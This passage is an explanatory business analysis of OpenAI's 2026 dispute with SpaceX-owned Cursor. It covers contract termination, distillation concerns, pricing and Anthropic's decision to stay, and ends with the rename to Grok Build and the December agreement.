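On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor. It used a change-of-control clause, which gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI proposed to end supply on 12 November, 76 days later, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed.

OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any future models, including Astra, which it was about to release. That decision took effect immediately, as State of AI points out, so Cursor's users would fall behind well before November.

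OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and gave two examples of Musk's companies breaking agreements. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network, and linked to an April 2023 New York Times article. It also cited xAI, and Techzine reports that Musk had acknowledged under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI used OpenAI data to train models in violation of OpenAI's terms.

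The xAI example is much more relevant because xAI was the part of SpaceX that could benefit from OpenAI's outputs, while the Twitter dispute was more than three years old. Neither example involved misconduct by Cursor, and IDC notes that nobody had accused the company of misusing OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also said that Astra's abilities gave it more responsibility for how customers used the model. Earlier in August, it had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, according to State of AI. That gave OpenAI good reason to be careful about who distributed Astra, but the argument applied less to its older models, which it was also withdrawing.

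The notice didn't mention Musk's recent $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury had decided against him because he filed it too late. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded to the notice with "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, said his team was talking with OpenAI to resolve the problem.

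The feud probably made an agreement harder, but OpenAI had a reason to give notice even if it hoped to stay. It would have lost its right to leave on these grounds if it had let the cancellation period pass, and giving notice still left it 76 days to negotiate.

### How much Cursor depended on OpenAI

Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. But OpenAI had recently estimated that the partnership would bring it more than $1 billion in revenue a year, according to a WIRED report summarized in AInauten's *OpenAI Cut Off a Billion-Dollar Customer to Avoid Elon Musk*.

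The two figures can't measure the same thing. Cursor's annualized revenue was about $4.6 billion after the closing, and 5% of that is $230 million, less than a quarter of OpenAI's estimate. Traffic may include many cheap requests to Cursor's own models, while people saved GPT for long, expensive jobs. OpenAI's estimate may have been a forecast that assumed Cursor would keep growing and would get Astra. Truell also had a reason to choose a measure that made OpenAI look unimportant.

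Truell's 5% figure probably understates the partnership's value to both companies. Even a small share of traffic can matter to a company that wants every leading model in one place. Truell also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. Cursor's customers had trusted it to be neutral in much the same way.

### Distillation

OpenAI's concern about xAI was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Engineers call the model that produces the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. With coding agents, it could work like this:

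1. The teacher works through many programming tasks, and the harness saves its commands, edits and explanations.
2. The student's developers discard the failures, for example by keeping only sessions in which the final code passed its tests.
3. The student goes through supervised training on the remaining sessions, as a model can with edits that programmers have accepted.

IDC describes distillation as a way to transfer part of a teacher model's performance to a student model without needing the teacher's parameters or original training data.

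Distillation is most useful on problems that the student model can hardly ever solve. Suppose Grok succeeds at a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts. If xAI has it try such a task eight times, the chance of even one success is about 0.8%, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. A recording of GPT solving the task shows Grok the steps directly. Once Grok can solve it occasionally, reinforcement learning can raise its success rate. Imitation alone tends to leave a student somewhat behind its teacher, so distillation is better for catching up to a rival than for overtaking it.

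A rival can buy a teacher model's outputs without Cursor. One of the agent jobs in the earlier price comparison cost $1.80 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a million would cost $1.8 million at list prices, a trivial sum next to SpaceX's spending on AI. Price therefore does little to protect a model company, which relies heavily on its terms of service.

Cursor's sessions would still make better training material than sessions a rival bought to train on, because customers have already paid for them and they show which results programmers kept. IDC points out that Cursor could produce a large stream of OpenAI outputs covering writing, debugging and reviewing code. Misuse would also be hard for OpenAI to spot, since the requests would come from Cursor's customers doing ordinary work.

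Distillation is common and often legitimate. xAI used it to train Grok 4.6 on examples produced by Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 also learned from explanations by unnamed "other models", but these could have been xAI's own or open models, so they aren't evidence that xAI broke anyone's terms. Still, after Musk's testimony, OpenAI had reason to want more than a general promise.

### Paying OpenAI directly

Under OpenAI's August plan, developers could have kept using its models in Cursor after the shutoff by entering an API key from their own OpenAI accounts. An API key is a kind of password that OpenAI uses to identify whom to bill. Developers would have paid OpenAI for each token on top of their Cursor subscription (Gear Live, 2026).

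The 100 monthly jobs in the earlier example would cost $180 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or $200 including Cursor's $20 Pro plan. OpenAI's subscription also costs $200 a month, but it includes well over $1,000 of model use. A programmer who used $1,000 of GPT a month would pay $1,020 in Cursor and $200 in Codex. Using their own key in Cursor was practical for occasional users, but heavy users had a strong reason to switch to Codex.

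It was also less convenient. IDC expected developers to lose Cursor's built-in selection, billing and routing for OpenAI's models. OpenAI would have gained a contract with each customer, making it easier to trace misuse and enforce its terms. But requests made with a user's own key still pass through Cursor's servers, so Cursor could technically still have recorded the outputs, and OpenAI would have depended on SpaceX to follow the rules.

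European law offered Cursor's users little help. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). From January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. But no authority had ruled on whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules.

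Even if it does, the rules only protect customers who want to leave a provider. A developer might be able to use them to move from Cursor to another tool, but couldn't use them to make OpenAI keep supplying Cursor. Likewise, the change-of-control clauses that analysts recommended in April can let a company out of its contract with Cursor, but can't keep GPT in the product.

### Why Anthropic stayed

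A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Brown said Cursor had been a reliable partner since Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gear Live reports.

This was a surprising choice for Anthropic, which had been quicker than most companies to cut off competitors. In June 2025, when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another AI coding startup, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, said it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. That summer Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over benchmarking, and in January it blocked xAI's engineers. State of AI adds that Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from building competing products, while OpenAI's and Google's narrower terms restrict training competing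 models. Anthropic therefore had at least as strong a contractual case for leaving as OpenAI did.

Brown didn't explain the decision, but Anthropic had more to lose by leaving than OpenAI did. State of AI reports that Claude was the most used model family in Cursor and estimates that leaving would have given competitors "several billion dollars" of annualized demand. That estimate looks high for a company of Cursor's size, but even $1 billion would be a lot to give up. OpenAI's planned exit also made staying more attractive, because many users who lost GPT would probably turn to Claude.

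Anthropic also rented a large part of Colossus, under a lease that SpaceX could end on 90 days' notice. IDC and Zeff both considered the lease a plausible reason for Anthropic to keep supplying Cursor. The behavior of the three main suppliers fits this explanation, since Anthropic and Google rented computing power from SpaceX and kept their models in Cursor, while OpenAI, which wasn't among SpaceX's large tenants, gave notice. But three companies are too few to prove it, and OpenAI was also the only one that Musk had just taken to court.

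Distillation may still be a serious risk despite Anthropic's decision. If Claude handled more of Cursor's work than GPT did, SpaceX had access to more of Claude's output. Anthropic may have had better protection in its contract or decided that the revenue and computing power were worth the risk. Its reasoning would change if it found another source of computing power or if Grok began to take customers from Claude Code.

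### From Cursor to Grok Build

When SpaceX renamed Cursor on 30 November, OpenAI's future in the product was still uncertain. The 12 November deadline had passed, and OpenAI had extended access without announcing a new end date. SpaceX didn't mention OpenAI's position when it announced the new name.

SpaceX said it had rewritten the product from scratch and made it three to ten times faster, but the main change was to the Agents Window, where users give agents work and follow their progress. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), the new window no longer relies on the internal structure of VS Code and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. Switching between long conversations used to take several seconds and is now almost instant. A small team used Grok Build's own agents to finish a job in weeks that it had expected to take months. The new window is still in public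 testing.

The code editor, users' existing agent sessions and other companies' models all stayed. AlternativeTo reports that the older Grok Build, xAI's terminal agent, now runs models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, which anyone can download. It can also import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions begun there or in Codex. This makes it easier for rivals' customers to try SpaceX's tool without giving up Claude.

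Truell, now senior vice president for AI software in SpaceX's AI unit, said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice, according to Ehsan. The changes to the terminal agent support this, since SpaceX could have kept it exclusive to Grok. But offering rivals' models also depends on the rivals supplying them, which Truell could not promise.

The name Grok Build may put some people off. It helps SpaceX present the product as part of a family with the Grok assistant, the Grok Bot agent and Grok Origin, a place for agents to store code. But it also implies to new users that this is the tool for Grok, which is misleading for a product that runs Claude and GPT. Microsoft avoided this problem with GitHub Copilot, whose name doesn't refer to any one model.

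There is little evidence yet of how developers have reacted. The rename is five days old, and SpaceX has released no usage figures for the period. Ehsan's warning that the Grok name may suggest lock-in is a reasonable guess about programmers' opinions. At least one user had already complained, after Grok 4.5 came out, that every new chat opened with Grok selected, though this may have been a bug. A default like that could have more effect than the name on which model people use.

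### The December agreement

On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the renamed product. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the agreement also expands access to Astra for developers and businesses. According to Constantin, the Grok Build account said minutes before OpenAI's announcement that the product now had the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2.

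OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by the two teams had made it possible. The companies haven't published the terms or described the technical work.

Keeping a model's outputs out of a competitor's training data is hard because the code it writes can stay in the programmer's files. Suppose GPT writes a function on Monday and the programmer accepts it. On Tuesday the programmer asks Grok to extend the same file. Grok reads GPT's code as part of its input, so the record of Tuesday's session contains OpenAI's output even though the programmer used only Grok that day. To keep that output out of training, Cursor would have to track which model wrote each piece of code, or leave out any project that GPT had worked on. OpenAI would also want a way to check that Cursor had done so. The technical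 progress may have been on problems like these, but that is speculation.

Twitter's alleged breach and Musk's testimony had not changed between August and December, so OpenAI must have changed its mind for other reasons. The new protections may have satisfied it. The estimated $1 billion a year was also a strong incentive, especially as Anthropic was ready to take over the work. OpenAI's notice probably improved its bargaining position too, because SpaceX needed GPT to keep promising customers every leading model.

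The dispute still delayed Cursor users' access to Astra. The model was available elsewhere by 21 September, when xAI compared Grok 4.7 with it, but Cursor didn't add it to its menu until December. For at least ten weeks, people who wanted OpenAI's best coding model had a reason to use Codex instead.

### PitchBook's prediction so far

In April, PitchBook wrote that buying Cursor would presumably end model choice in the product and push it toward Grok. It thought this might alienate the users who made Cursor valuable, but said it was too early to predict what xAI would do. Model choice could decline in several ways, and the outcomes so far have differed.

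| Possible sign of decline | Record by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rivals' models disappear from the product | No. Claude, Google's models and GPT-6 are all available |
| SpaceX's other coding tool accepts only Grok | No. The terminal agent now runs rivals' models too |
| Rivals' new models arrive late | Yes, for Astra, because OpenAI withheld it |
| Rivals' models become more expensive to use | SpaceX announced no changes to plans or prices with the rename |
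| The product favors Grok | Partly. It has Grok's name, and SpaceX develops the model and the harness together |

PitchBook was wrong about the selection of models but partly right about the move toward Grok. It also expected SpaceX to limit users' choice of models, but the only serious threat to that choice so far came from OpenAI. The purchase did cause that threat, since OpenAI couldn't have used its change-of-control clause without it.

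The record covers less than four months, and SpaceX had good reason to keep offering rivals' models during that time. Grok 4.7 trails the best coding models, so removing Claude or GPT would have sent many customers to Claude Code or Codex. If a later Grok matches those models, SpaceX will lose fewer customers by restricting access to them. Rivals will also have more reason to withdraw their models, because Cursor would be selling a stronger competitor to their products.

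Truell's promise doesn't bind SpaceX in that situation. State of AI notes that companies often advertise model choice but rarely put it in a contract. It advises customers to ask which models a supplier has committed to provide and how much notice the supplier must give before removing one. A company that chose Cursor mainly for Claude would need those answers in writing.
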